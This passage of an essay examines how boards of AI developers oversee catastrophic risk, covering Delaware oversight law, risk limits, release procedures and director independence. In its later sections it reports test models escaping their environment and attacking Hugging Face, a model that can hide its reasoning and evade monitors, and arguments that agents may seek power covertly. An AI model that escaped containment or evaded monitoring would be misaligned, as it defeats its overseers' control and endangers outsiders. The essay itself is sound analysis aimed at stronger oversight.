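The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The settlement also required Boeing to set up a board committee on aerospace safety, appoint at least three directors with relevant expertise and separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers. Zurn (2026), in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the suit in August. The opinion described a board that had safety on the agenda of every meeting. Its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years and received reports on defective parts, debris left in aircraft, missing tools and incorrect records, and on management's plans to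 deal with them.

The shareholders argued that these reports were red flags that the board had ignored. According to Ervine's *Duty of Oversight* (2026), Zurn thought the shareholders were trying to turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". A red flag must also be "sufficiently similar" to the harm that follows. *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a client note from the law firm Debevoise, adds that the warning must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company, and that the directors must have consciously ignored it.

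This rule seems right for reports, because directors would have a reason to ask for fewer items in a risk register if each one could later become evidence against them. But the door plug still came off after Boeing had adopted the reforms from the first settlement, and a director can satisfy the duty without making the product safe. Debevoise advises boards to record how they deal with risks as they go along, which is sensible, though keeping records is easier than fixing problems in production.

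### Officers

In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held for the first time that executives owe a duty of oversight too, as King & Spalding's *Delaware Chancery Court Holds Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* explains. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused David Fairhurst, its former head of human resources, of committing sexual harassment and ignoring signs of it across the company. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster let the claim against him go ahead. An executive's duty is usually narrower than a director's because it covers mainly the executive's own part of the business, though the executive may have to report an especially serious warning about another part to the chief executive or the board.

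Five weeks later Laster dismissed the case. The directors had known about the harassment complaints but had responded with new policies and training, and he found no sign of bad faith. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit on Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that Laster also dismissed the claim against Fairhurst, because the board could decide for itself whether to sue him. The law firm thinks this leaves some doubt about how much weight the January ruling carries.

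The January ruling suggests that an AI company's head of research could owe the company damages for hiding a dangerous test result from the board. But if the directors are impartial, they can decide not to sue, and shareholders will find it hard to overrule them.

### Why a bad gamble is seldom a breach

Under the business judgment rule, American judges generally do not review whether a business decision was wise. They accept it if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith. Allen wrote that directors are not liable even for a decision a judge considers "stupid" or "egregious" if they followed a rational process or honestly tried to advance the company's interests.

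*In re Citigroup* (2009) applied this thinking to oversight. Citigroup had lost billions of dollars on securities backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit). Its shareholders listed warnings that they said the directors should have heeded, such as falling house prices and failing mortgage lenders. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claim because the warnings pointed to a worsening market, not to wrongdoing inside the bank, and the shareholders did not dispute that Citigroup had procedures for monitoring risk.

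Chandler worried that courts would judge directors in hindsight. A bank makes money by taking risks, and after a loss, a judge can hardly tell whether the decision was reckless or just unlucky. If directors had to pay whenever a court later disagreed with them, they would avoid risks that most shareholders want them to take. Monitoring for crime is different because directors have no discretion to let the company break the law.

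The distinction is harder to apply to safety. In 2020 it emerged that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in software made by SolarWinds, an American company, and used it to spy on customers, including federal agencies. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed their suit in 2022 because two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity and the shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds broke any law by having weak security. He left open whether directors could ever be liable for neglecting a purely commercial risk, but thought it would take an extreme case.

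### Three versions of an AI company

None of these cases concerned an AI developer, so applying them to one requires an analogy. Suppose the hypothetical $2 billion company from the earlier sections is incorporated in Delaware and sells a model that can find weaknesses in computer networks. Criminals use it to shut down a chain of hospitals. The company loses $300 million in penalties, settlements and cancelled contracts, and its shareholders inspect the board minutes before suing.

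In the first version, the board received no reports on dangerous capabilities. The safety team had tested the model and warned the chief executive, but the directors heard only that the launch had gone well. No committee was responsible for safety, and managers had no instructions about what to pass on. A claim on these facts has the best chance of surviving a motion to dismiss because it closely resembles the Blue Bell claim. The company can't answer it by pointing to its safety team, just as Blue Bell couldn't rely on its manuals and audits. But a safety committee that met a few times a year might defeat the claim, even if it asked poor questions.

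In the second version, the board received three incident reports, each describing users getting past the safeguard meant to stop the model from helping with break-ins. The minutes record no questions and no instructions to management, and the hospital attackers used the same method. This claim could survive too, if the reports showed that the company was breaking the law or heading for serious losses. A yearly presentation saying that "models can be misused" would be too general. The shareholders would also have to persuade the judge that the directors had deliberately done nothing, rather than trusted managers to handle the problem.

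An oversight claim would probably fail if the directors had ordered a fix, even a late one. Walgreens pharmacists had been supplying insulin pens in boxes of five even when patients needed fewer, and the company later paid $209.2 million to settle with the government. *2024 Caremark Developments*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the board discussed a whistleblower's lawsuit over the practice at several meetings and that the company then reprogrammed its system. The court dismissed the shareholders' case.

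In the third version, the directors read the test results, discuss them for a day and approve the release. They know about the 1% chance of a $50 billion accident, and no law forbids the release. A judge would almost certainly dismiss this claim. The directors made an informed choice, and they can argue that it served the company, which expected to be $80 million better off. The result might change if a director stood to gain personally from the release or if the board knew that the release was illegal.

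Directors breach the duty of oversight by deliberately failing to pay attention, so those who understood the danger best are the least likely to be liable for it. The duty is therefore a poor check on a board that pays attention but is willing to risk other people's safety.

### Is AI safety "mission critical"?

Shareholders of a specialised AI developer have a good argument that safety is central to its business. Such a company sells little except access to its models, as Blue Bell sold little except ice cream, and one serious accident could drive away its customers. Anthropic's charter makes responsible development part of the company's purpose, so its directors could hardly call safety a side issue. At Alphabet or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, directors could argue that AI is only one of many businesses. Boeing also made military aircraft and spacecraft, so the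 first Boeing decision weakens that argument but doesn't defeat it.

However, Strine wrote about central *compliance* risks, so a risk's importance to the company is not enough to make directors liable. Food and aircraft manufacturers must follow detailed safety laws. If no statute specifies how an AI developer must test a model, its directors can argue, as SolarWinds' directors could, that a dangerous release was at worst a commercial mistake.

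New laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) weaken that defence. They require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which makes some safety failures breaches of law. Suppose the third version of the invented company has promised a certain safeguard before release in its published framework, and a statute requires it to follow that framework. If the directors knowingly approve the release without the safeguard, they are causing the company to break the law. Delaware courts treat that as bad faith even if the fine is much smaller than the expected profit.

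The effect depends on what the company promised. If the framework allows the release, the directors have complied with it and the 1% risk remains a business risk. A board worried about liability may therefore prefer a vague framework to a strict one, though legislators presumably wanted the opposite.

### What Delaware changed in 2025

Delaware amended its company law in March 2025, mainly to give directors and controlling shareholders more protection when they have a personal interest in a deal. The amendments did not change the duty of oversight, but they made it harder for shareholders to gather evidence. Shareholders who ask to inspect a company's records are now largely limited to formal documents, such as minutes and papers given to the board, whereas judges had previously sometimes ordered companies to hand over directors' emails as well.

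This should make little difference to the first version of the invented case, where the shareholders rely on what is missing from the minutes. It could defeat their claim in the second version if the three incident reports reached directors by email or chat message and nobody mentioned them at a meeting. Directors who get warnings informally may now be safer than those who get them in a board paper, but if a company has no proper minutes, a judge can order it to produce other records instead.

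### Whose losses count

Directors owe the duty of oversight to the company and its shareholders. The suit against Blue Bell's directors was therefore about the company's losses, and the families of the three people who died had to bring separate claims. If an accident hurt thousands of people but cost the company nothing, shareholders would have no damages to recover.

In the invented case, the $48 billion in losses that would fall on outsiders is not part of an oversight suit. The directors also could not pay anything close to the company's own $2 billion loss. The $237.5 million that Boeing received was among the largest settlements of its kind, and it equals about half of 1% of $48 billion.

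Outsiders might still get something if the accident bankrupted the company. A court-appointed trustee could then take over the claim against the directors and divide any money recovered among the creditors, including people with injury claims. The amount would be limited to what the directors and their insurers could pay.

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation could make a somewhat broader argument, that directors who knowingly ignore dangers to the public are neglecting one of the company's purposes. But the damages would still depend on what the company had lost.

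### A stricter rule in Germany

German law is harder on directors. Members of a company's management board, who are its executives, are liable for ordinary negligence and not only for bad faith. The company cannot exempt them in its charter, and they must prove that they acted with proper care. They must also set up a system that detects threats to the company's survival early, including threats that involve no lawbreaking. German directors have a business judgment rule, so they could still avoid liability for an informed decision to make a risky but lawful release. But a management board that set up a poor reporting system in good faith would face a much greater risk of liability than AmSouth's directors did.

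In 2013 a Munich court ordered Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, a former finance chief of the engineering group Siemens, to pay the company €15 million because he had not made sure that it had an effective system for preventing bribery. The court did not require proof that he knew he was neglecting his job. Neubürger appealed and later settled with Siemens for €2.5 million. Such judgments are rare, partly because the supervisory board normally decides whether to sue executives, and its members may have approved of what the executives did.

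## Leadership through risk limits and release decisions

Courts rarely punish directors who understand and accept a 1% chance of a $50 billion accident, so whether a company takes such a risk depends largely on what its board has decided beforehand. The board leads partly by setting the company's risk appetite and by choosing which decisions to delegate to management and which to reserve for itself.

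Company law lets boards choose most of the decisions they reserve for themselves. Under Delaware's statute, a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors can delegate a great deal. Listed companies in Britain usually keep a written list of "matters reserved for the board", such as large acquisitions and annual budgets. In Germany the supervisory board doesn't run the company, but the law requires that some types of transaction be subject to its consent.

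### Overseeing without managing

A board oversees a release by setting a risk limit, checking that management keeps to it and stepping in if management doesn't. If the board picks the tests, redesigns the safeguards or sets the launch date, it is managing the release. Approving a single release falls somewhere between oversight and management.

Blue Bell's directors did too little when they left managers to decide how much contamination was worth reporting. If an AI company's board sets no limit, its executives set one by default, because staff learn from each launch how much risk the company will accept.

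Non-executive directors work part-time, so a board that does too much has less time for the most important decisions. It also becomes less able to judge management. If directors choose safeguards that later fail, they will be investigating their own work, and the chief executive can reply that the board got what it asked for. The IIA keeps internal auditors out of management's decisions for the same reason.

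### Three ways to write a limit

A statement such as "We have a low appetite for catastrophic risk" gives a product manager almost no guidance. In 2013 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, published principles that separate a bank's risk appetite from its risk capacity, the most it could lose before breaking its obligations. A board then turns the appetite into limits for particular parts of the business. Capacity is a poor guide for an AI developer because its models might do far more damage than the company could pay for, so its board has to state the limit in terms of harm to other people.

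A *capability threshold* describes what a model must be able to do to trigger extra precautions. OpenAI applies a "Critical" threshold to cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can meet it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Staff can test for this before a release, but small changes in wording can greatly raise or lower the threshold.

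Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risk, has a threshold for models that automate AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach twice its earlier speed, plausibly because of that automation. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the policy to make clear that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research twice as fast as it would otherwise be but other sources of progress declined and the overall pace stayed the same. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, so its directors should treat a new definition as a possible change in how much risk they allow.

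A *required safeguard* is a protection that must be in place before a company releases a model. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises automated filters at least as robust as its first generation. A board can easily find out whether a filter is running, but judging whether it is good enough is much harder. Anthropic also used to list specific controls for future models. It now considers such lists too rigid and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, which gives its staff more freedom and its directors fewer specific requirements to check against.

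The third kind of limit is a *tolerated probability of a stated harm*. Aviation regulators, for example, expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The limit must define the harm as well as set its probability. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a $50 billion accident with no casualties would not count.

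Aircraft engineers know how often many parts fail, but nobody has comparable records for a new AI model. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung therefore recommend that companies first decide what probability of harm they would tolerate and use it to help set capability thresholds. Companies would then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because they can measure capabilities more reliably than risks.

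### From the board's limit to a release

The invented company sells a model that can find weaknesses in computer networks. A general release would earn $100 million and would carry a 1% chance of the $50 billion accident. If we ignore any benefit to customers, the release breaks even for society at a 0.2% chance of an accident, because 0.2% of $50 billion is $100 million. The board wants a margin, so it sets the limit at 0.1% in the first year. Management may approve a release below that limit and must bring one above it to the board.

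Management reached its estimate of about 1% by multiplying three numbers. It expects 20 capable criminal groups to try to misuse the model in a year. It gives each group a 5% chance of getting past the safeguard, and a group that gets past it a 1% chance of causing the accident. The resulting estimate is ten times the limit. The company can lower the risk by strengthening the safeguard or by selling only to vetted customers, which would leave perhaps two groups with access.

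| Plan | Groups that try | Chance of passing the safeguard | Chance of the accident after that | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release, present safeguard | 20 | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| General release, stronger safeguard | 20 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Vetted customers, present safeguard | 2 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

To meet the board's limit for a general release, the engineers must ensure that no more than one serious attempt in 200 gets past the safeguard. Testers would need to make about 600 independent attempts without a single success to be 95% confident of that, or about 950 in total if one succeeded. The attempts would also have to resemble what criminals would try, and criminals share methods, so one success could quickly lead to 20.

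If the stronger safeguard isn't ready, management can sell to vetted customers without asking the board. This may be unwise even though the plan meets the limit. If those sales earned only $40 million, they wouldn't cover the expected loss of $50 million.

The least reliable estimate is the 1% chance that a group that gets past the safeguard causes the accident, because no test can measure it. If the true figure is 3%, selling to vetted customers carries a 0.3% risk, which exceeds the limit. The board should say in advance whether its limit applies to management's best guess or to a cautious estimate. Otherwise, an executive who wants to launch can choose whichever one favors launching.

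### A real threshold: Astra

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in the summer of 2026. In July it disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and it released the model two days later.

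The threshold and the July incident together changed how management acted. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. It also began monitoring far more of its internal work, and the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work itself.

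The evidence on Astra's safeguards was mixed. The model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, the predecessor tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was also better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI accepted this weaker monitoring along with the apparent improvement in behavior.

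That may have been a reasonable trade-off, but outsiders can't compare it with a limit set by the board. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but doesn't define that as a probability. The 91.5% figure covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring, so the figure doesn't show how often a determined attacker would succeed.

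The rules for a Critical model were also incomplete when OpenAI needed them. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that threshold. Not For Private Gain points out that Astra reached it first, so staff had to work out the safeguards while preparing the release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then revising the framework. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for documenting the safety of training runs as still in progress. When a company sets a limit only after it has built a model that reaches it, the people who want to release the model have too much influence over the limit.

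### Who decides on a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. Stokel-Walker reports that, in practice, the final decision falls to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the framework lets the board reverse them.

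OpenAI published a second document in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says that framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Not For Private Gain found the new document weaker, partly because it applies largely to models released outside the company and leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical level. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each breach of its published framework, so OpenAI has some reason to leave its stricter promises out of the new document.

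At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months on the company's models and whether their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, approve the report and decide on any release that depends on it. They then send the report and their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is also a director and so always knows of the decisions beforehand, but the policy normally gives the other directors no vote. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic to defer to its board on such questions.

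The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if the "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The argument is that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already about as dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts this among "special cases", but Anthropic will often be able to make the argument, because several companies release similar models within weeks of one another. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the argument has played a major role. Presumably the two officers who approve the report do, so they may also decide whether the board reviews their decision.

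Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". In February 2026 the company replaced this promise with plans it expects to achieve alone and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. It argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The case for the change is serious, but directors have much more to argue about when a limit depends on competitors than when it depends only on the model.

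Google DeepMind and Meta leave release decisions to management. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 required a "safety case", a documented argument that a model's risks are acceptable, before general release of a model that reached one of its critical capability levels. An internal governance body had to accept the argument. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 gave the decision to a review led by senior executives. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, and to hold back one that would significantly help someone cause one. Neither framework included a specific role for the parent company's directors. Developers revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each.

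| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | What the board must see first | Who may reverse or halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025, with later agreements) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Its safety committee gets a briefing on major releases | The safety committee or the board |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nothing, unless marginal risk plays a major role | The board; also the trust where its approval is necessary |
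| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Staff who write the safety case | An internal governance body | Nothing specified | Senior management, or Alphabet's board under its general powers |
| Meta (February 2025) | Research and risk staff | Senior executives | Nothing specified | Senior management, or Meta's board under its general powers |

Any of these boards could order the chief executive to stop a release if it heard about the release in time, but the published procedures at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta don't normally ensure that the board will hear in time.

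### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up a safety committee in May 2024, as the company began training a new model. Its first members were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, so Altman was helping to advise the board on the safety of his own decisions.

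In September 2024 the committee became what OpenAI calls an independent oversight committee. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Company leaders would brief them on safety tests for major releases. Together with the full board, they could delay a release until their concerns were resolved.

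The 2025 agreement with California's attorney general strengthened the committee, which now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation and oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require new safeguards and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds, so members can act when they think a threshold is too lenient. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board and can observe the company's board meetings.

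Kolter interprets the committee's job broadly. In an interview published by Fortune (2025) soon after the agreement, he said it covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", well beyond threats to human survival. The article's examples ranged from help with weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot that harms users' mental health. However, OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, so the limits of that right are unclear.

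Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He is a prominent researcher on making AI systems do what people intend and had worked on AI safety for the American government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site, notes that his appointment came about six weeks before the deadline for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. Kolter and Christiano give the committee more technical expertise than most boards have.

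The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions it had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. He said there had been no pushback. This record is more reassuring than a power that has never been used, but it doesn't show how the committee would fare in a real dispute. Management may have complied because it accepted the committee's authority, or because the delays were short and did the company little harm. Kolter is not known to have given an example of the committee stopping a release that Altman was determined to make.

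The committee's part in the Astra decision is unclear. OpenAI did not mention it in the announcements of 1 and 3 September, though the company's rules call for a briefing before a major release.

The Hugging Face incident exposed a different weakness. The models that broke out were still in testing, so a power to halt releases could not have stopped them. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's disclosures. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. The committee's remit covers development, but by September OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems, though it did say the committee would oversee the investigation.

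The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them with oversight. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same lawsuit that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". That description fits poorly with the Foundation's power to halt the company's releases. The Foundation's directors presumably choose the committee's members, so a majority of the directors could replace any member they thought used that power too freely.

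### Should the board approve the most dangerous releases?

OpenAI's management can normally release a model unless the committee intervenes. A board that reserved the decision for itself would have to vote for the release first. The difference matters when directors are busy or unsure, because if they do nothing, the release goes ahead under the first arrangement but not under the second.

Boards already reserve for themselves decisions that are rare, large and hard to reverse. A Delaware board has to approve a merger, even one that affects almost nobody outside the company. It seems strange to give the same directors no vote on an AI release that could do $50 billion of damage to outsiders. If the board had to approve such releases, management would have to explain the risks in advance. The directors could not later claim that they had known nothing, and stakeholders would know to hold them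 responsible for a bad decision.

The risk of losing a lead while waiting for directors is a weak reason not to reserve a few decisions a year for the board. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that it might have reached the Critical threshold, which is enough time for a committee to read a report and meet several times. Speed matters much more when a model is already causing harm. The board should therefore let many people stop a model, including fairly junior safety staff, but reserve the right to approve the most dangerous ones.

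A more serious problem is that most directors cannot judge the evidence. They may approve whatever the chief executive puts in front of them, which is worse than no approval because it reassures everyone else. Directors need to notice when an argument depends on a number that nobody has measured, though they don't need to run the tests themselves. In the invented case, they would have to ask where the last 1% came from. A committee with two members like Kolter and Christiano could probably do this. A board without such people should recruit them or hire its own advisers before it takes on the decision.

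Shared decisions can also dilute responsibility, as Schuett warned about executives. A chief executive might prepare a release less carefully if the board makes the final decision. The board can reduce this danger by separating their roles. The chief executive would sign a statement that the evidence is complete and recommend the release, and the directors would decide only whether to accept the remaining risk. After an accident, though, directors who voted for the release would be reluctant to find fault with it, so someone else would have to lead the investigation.

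On balance, boards have good reason to reserve a short list of decisions for themselves. The list should include whether to release a model above the highest capability threshold, exceed the board's risk limit or loosen that limit. The Hugging Face incident suggests adding whether to keep training or testing a model that has escaped its controls. Management should decide on ordinary releases so that directors have enough time to consider the dangerous ones.

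### Paying executives for safety

A board that leaves release decisions to executives can still change their incentives through pay. Microsoft's board did this for cybersecurity after Chinese hackers broke into American officials' email accounts in 2023. From July 2024, a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses depended on their security work. Boeing made a larger change after the door plug accident by basing 60% of the annual bonus score for executives in its commercial aircraft business on safety and quality.

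These incentives can be small compared with the rest of an executive's pay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller bonus for the 2024 financial year because of the security failures, and received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, mostly in shares. Losing a bonus would matter very little to an AI executive with billions of dollars in company stock.

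The choice of performance measure also matters, because a board that pays executives for having few reported incidents gives them a reason to discourage staff from reporting any.

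## Integrity of directors and protection for staff who speak up

An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw a week before a launch needs a way to reach a director without going through the chief executive. The director must be willing to act on the warning, even at personal risk. The three lines model covers both needs under "integrity", which means that directors do their duty when it conflicts with their own interests and build a culture in which other people can do the same.

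The IIA gives self-interest as one reason not to simply trust managers, but it affects directors too. Nobody can inspect directors' motives, so stock exchanges and regulators check whether a director depends on the company for money, which is easier to establish.

### Formal independence and independence of mind

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not treat directors as independent if, in the past three years, the company employed them or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months. Board fees don't count towards the $120,000, and owning shares does not by itself disqualify anyone. Britain's code for listed companies is stricter, treating representation of a large shareholder, or more than nine years on the board, as a sign that a director may not be independent.

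A director can pass such tests and still have a strong reason to please management. Suppose a director owns 0.1% of the invented $2 billion company. The release that risks a $50 billion accident would make this director about $80,000 richer on average. The company also pays the director $300,000 a year, and the director expects to lose the seat for opposing the chief executive. If the director has three years left to serve, they would expect a vote against the release to cost them $900,000 in fees, which Nasdaq's test does not count.

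Independence of mind means reaching one's own judgement and acting on it. Gratitude and friendship can weaken it as much as money can. One question in the Blue Bell case was whether W. J. Rankin, a director and former finance chief of the ice cream maker, could judge its chief executive fairly. The chief executive's family had employed Rankin for 28 years and led a fundraising effort that put his name on a college building. The lower court thought he could, because he had once voted against letting the chief executive also chair the board. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, since opposing a colleague on one vote is much easier than deciding to sue him.

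Independent directors don't necessarily have the expertise to evaluate AI risk. A retired judge with no ties to an AI company, for example, may still have to trust management's account of the evidence.

### Two seats at OpenAI

Most directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the company it controls. Apart from Sam Altman, the chief executive, none of them has a management job there. But if the company's directors failed, anyone on both boards would have to vote on their own removal. One benefit of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors learn about the company's plans firsthand.

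Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the Foundation mainly handing out grants. She still worries about the shared directors, for whom "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Some directors also run businesses that deal with OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, a service that sells access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, co-founded Sierra, which builds customer service agents partly on OpenAI's models. A delayed model could matter to both businesses, though this need not affect how either man votes on safety.

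Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, does not sit on the company's board, so he never has to defend a decision he made as one of its directors. He is also a co-founder of Gray Swan AI, which tests models for security weaknesses and has AI developers among its customers. This outside interest probably pushes him towards caution, since stricter testing would bring such a firm more work, but the Foundation should still manage it.

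### Paul Christiano's ties and reasons

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano, the committee's newest member, explained why he joined. He sees a meaningful risk that AI capabilities will accelerate so fast that people permanently lose control of AI systems. He estimates this risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He describes these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

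OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano thinks full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years, and that the automated researchers could then improve their own successors very quickly. He also argues that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is no longer just theoretical.

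Christiano writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce AI risk to an acceptable level. He joined OpenAI because he believes the company could reduce that risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He lists slowing development among the steps a company can take alone. He adds that joining does not mean he endorses OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

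A board that wanted an obedient director would probably not have chosen someone who planned to publish this. That is some evidence of independent thinking, though Rankin's case is a reason not to make too much of it. Criticising an industry in general terms is much easier than voting to stop a particular release that colleagues want.

Christiano has extensive ties to AI companies and their evaluators. He worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He was also one of Anthropic's first trustees until 2024, when he left to lead AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that agreed that year to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models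 before release.

The government job could create two kinds of conflict. Federal law bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they personally worked on. If Christiano worked on the testing agreement with OpenAI, he could advise the Foundation about it privately but could not argue OpenAI's side to the government. A stricter rule would apply to someone who held both posts at once, who would have to stay out of government decisions that affected OpenAI's finances. Christiano does not mention the government job in his statement or name any decisions he will stay out of. The Foundation could settle the matter by publishing a short list of such decisions.

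### How Anthropic's trustees changed

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, which makes them more financially independent than most directors. It is less reassuring that the founders helped choose the first five. Law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Both could be true, since founders who care about safety would pick people who share that concern, and those people might find it hard to believe that the founders were being reckless.

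The first trustees were Christiano and the heads of the policy research institute RAND, two global health charities, and an organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. By October 2026 only Neil "Buddy" Shah remained. The founders' direct influence has faded because trustees have elected new trustees, but when Christiano left, the trust also lost its only member known for technical work on AI safety.

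### Finding experts without ties

Few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, so the people who understand these models best have usually worked at one of those organisations. They may still have friends, former students or shares there. A board that rejects everyone with such ties will probably rely on management's experts, whose ties are even stronger. Boards should accept some ties, disclose them and try to limit their effect.

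*Recusal* means that a director stays out of a decision in which they have a conflict of interest. It works for narrow conflicts, such as when D'Angelo could leave the room while the board discussed a contract with Poe. It doesn't work for directors who sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company, because they would have to recuse themselves from almost everything the Foundation decides about the company. Recusal can also exclude the director who knows most about the subject from the decision.

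Outside advisers can supply expertise the board lacks for a single decision, such as whether a safeguard was tested realistically. The board should choose, instruct and pay them itself, because advisers who hope for more work from management may soften their findings. Even then, they examine only what the board thinks to ask about.

Experts on the board's own staff could follow the company's tests from week to week and tell directors which questions to ask. Hiring five at $1 million each would cost the OpenAI Foundation $5 million a year, about 0.004% of the $130 billion its stake was worth in 2025. The experts might grow close to the people they monitor, so the board would need to hire and dismiss them itself, as it does with the head of internal audit. This seems the most useful remedy for a board of part-time directors, and the cost is small given the decisions at stake.

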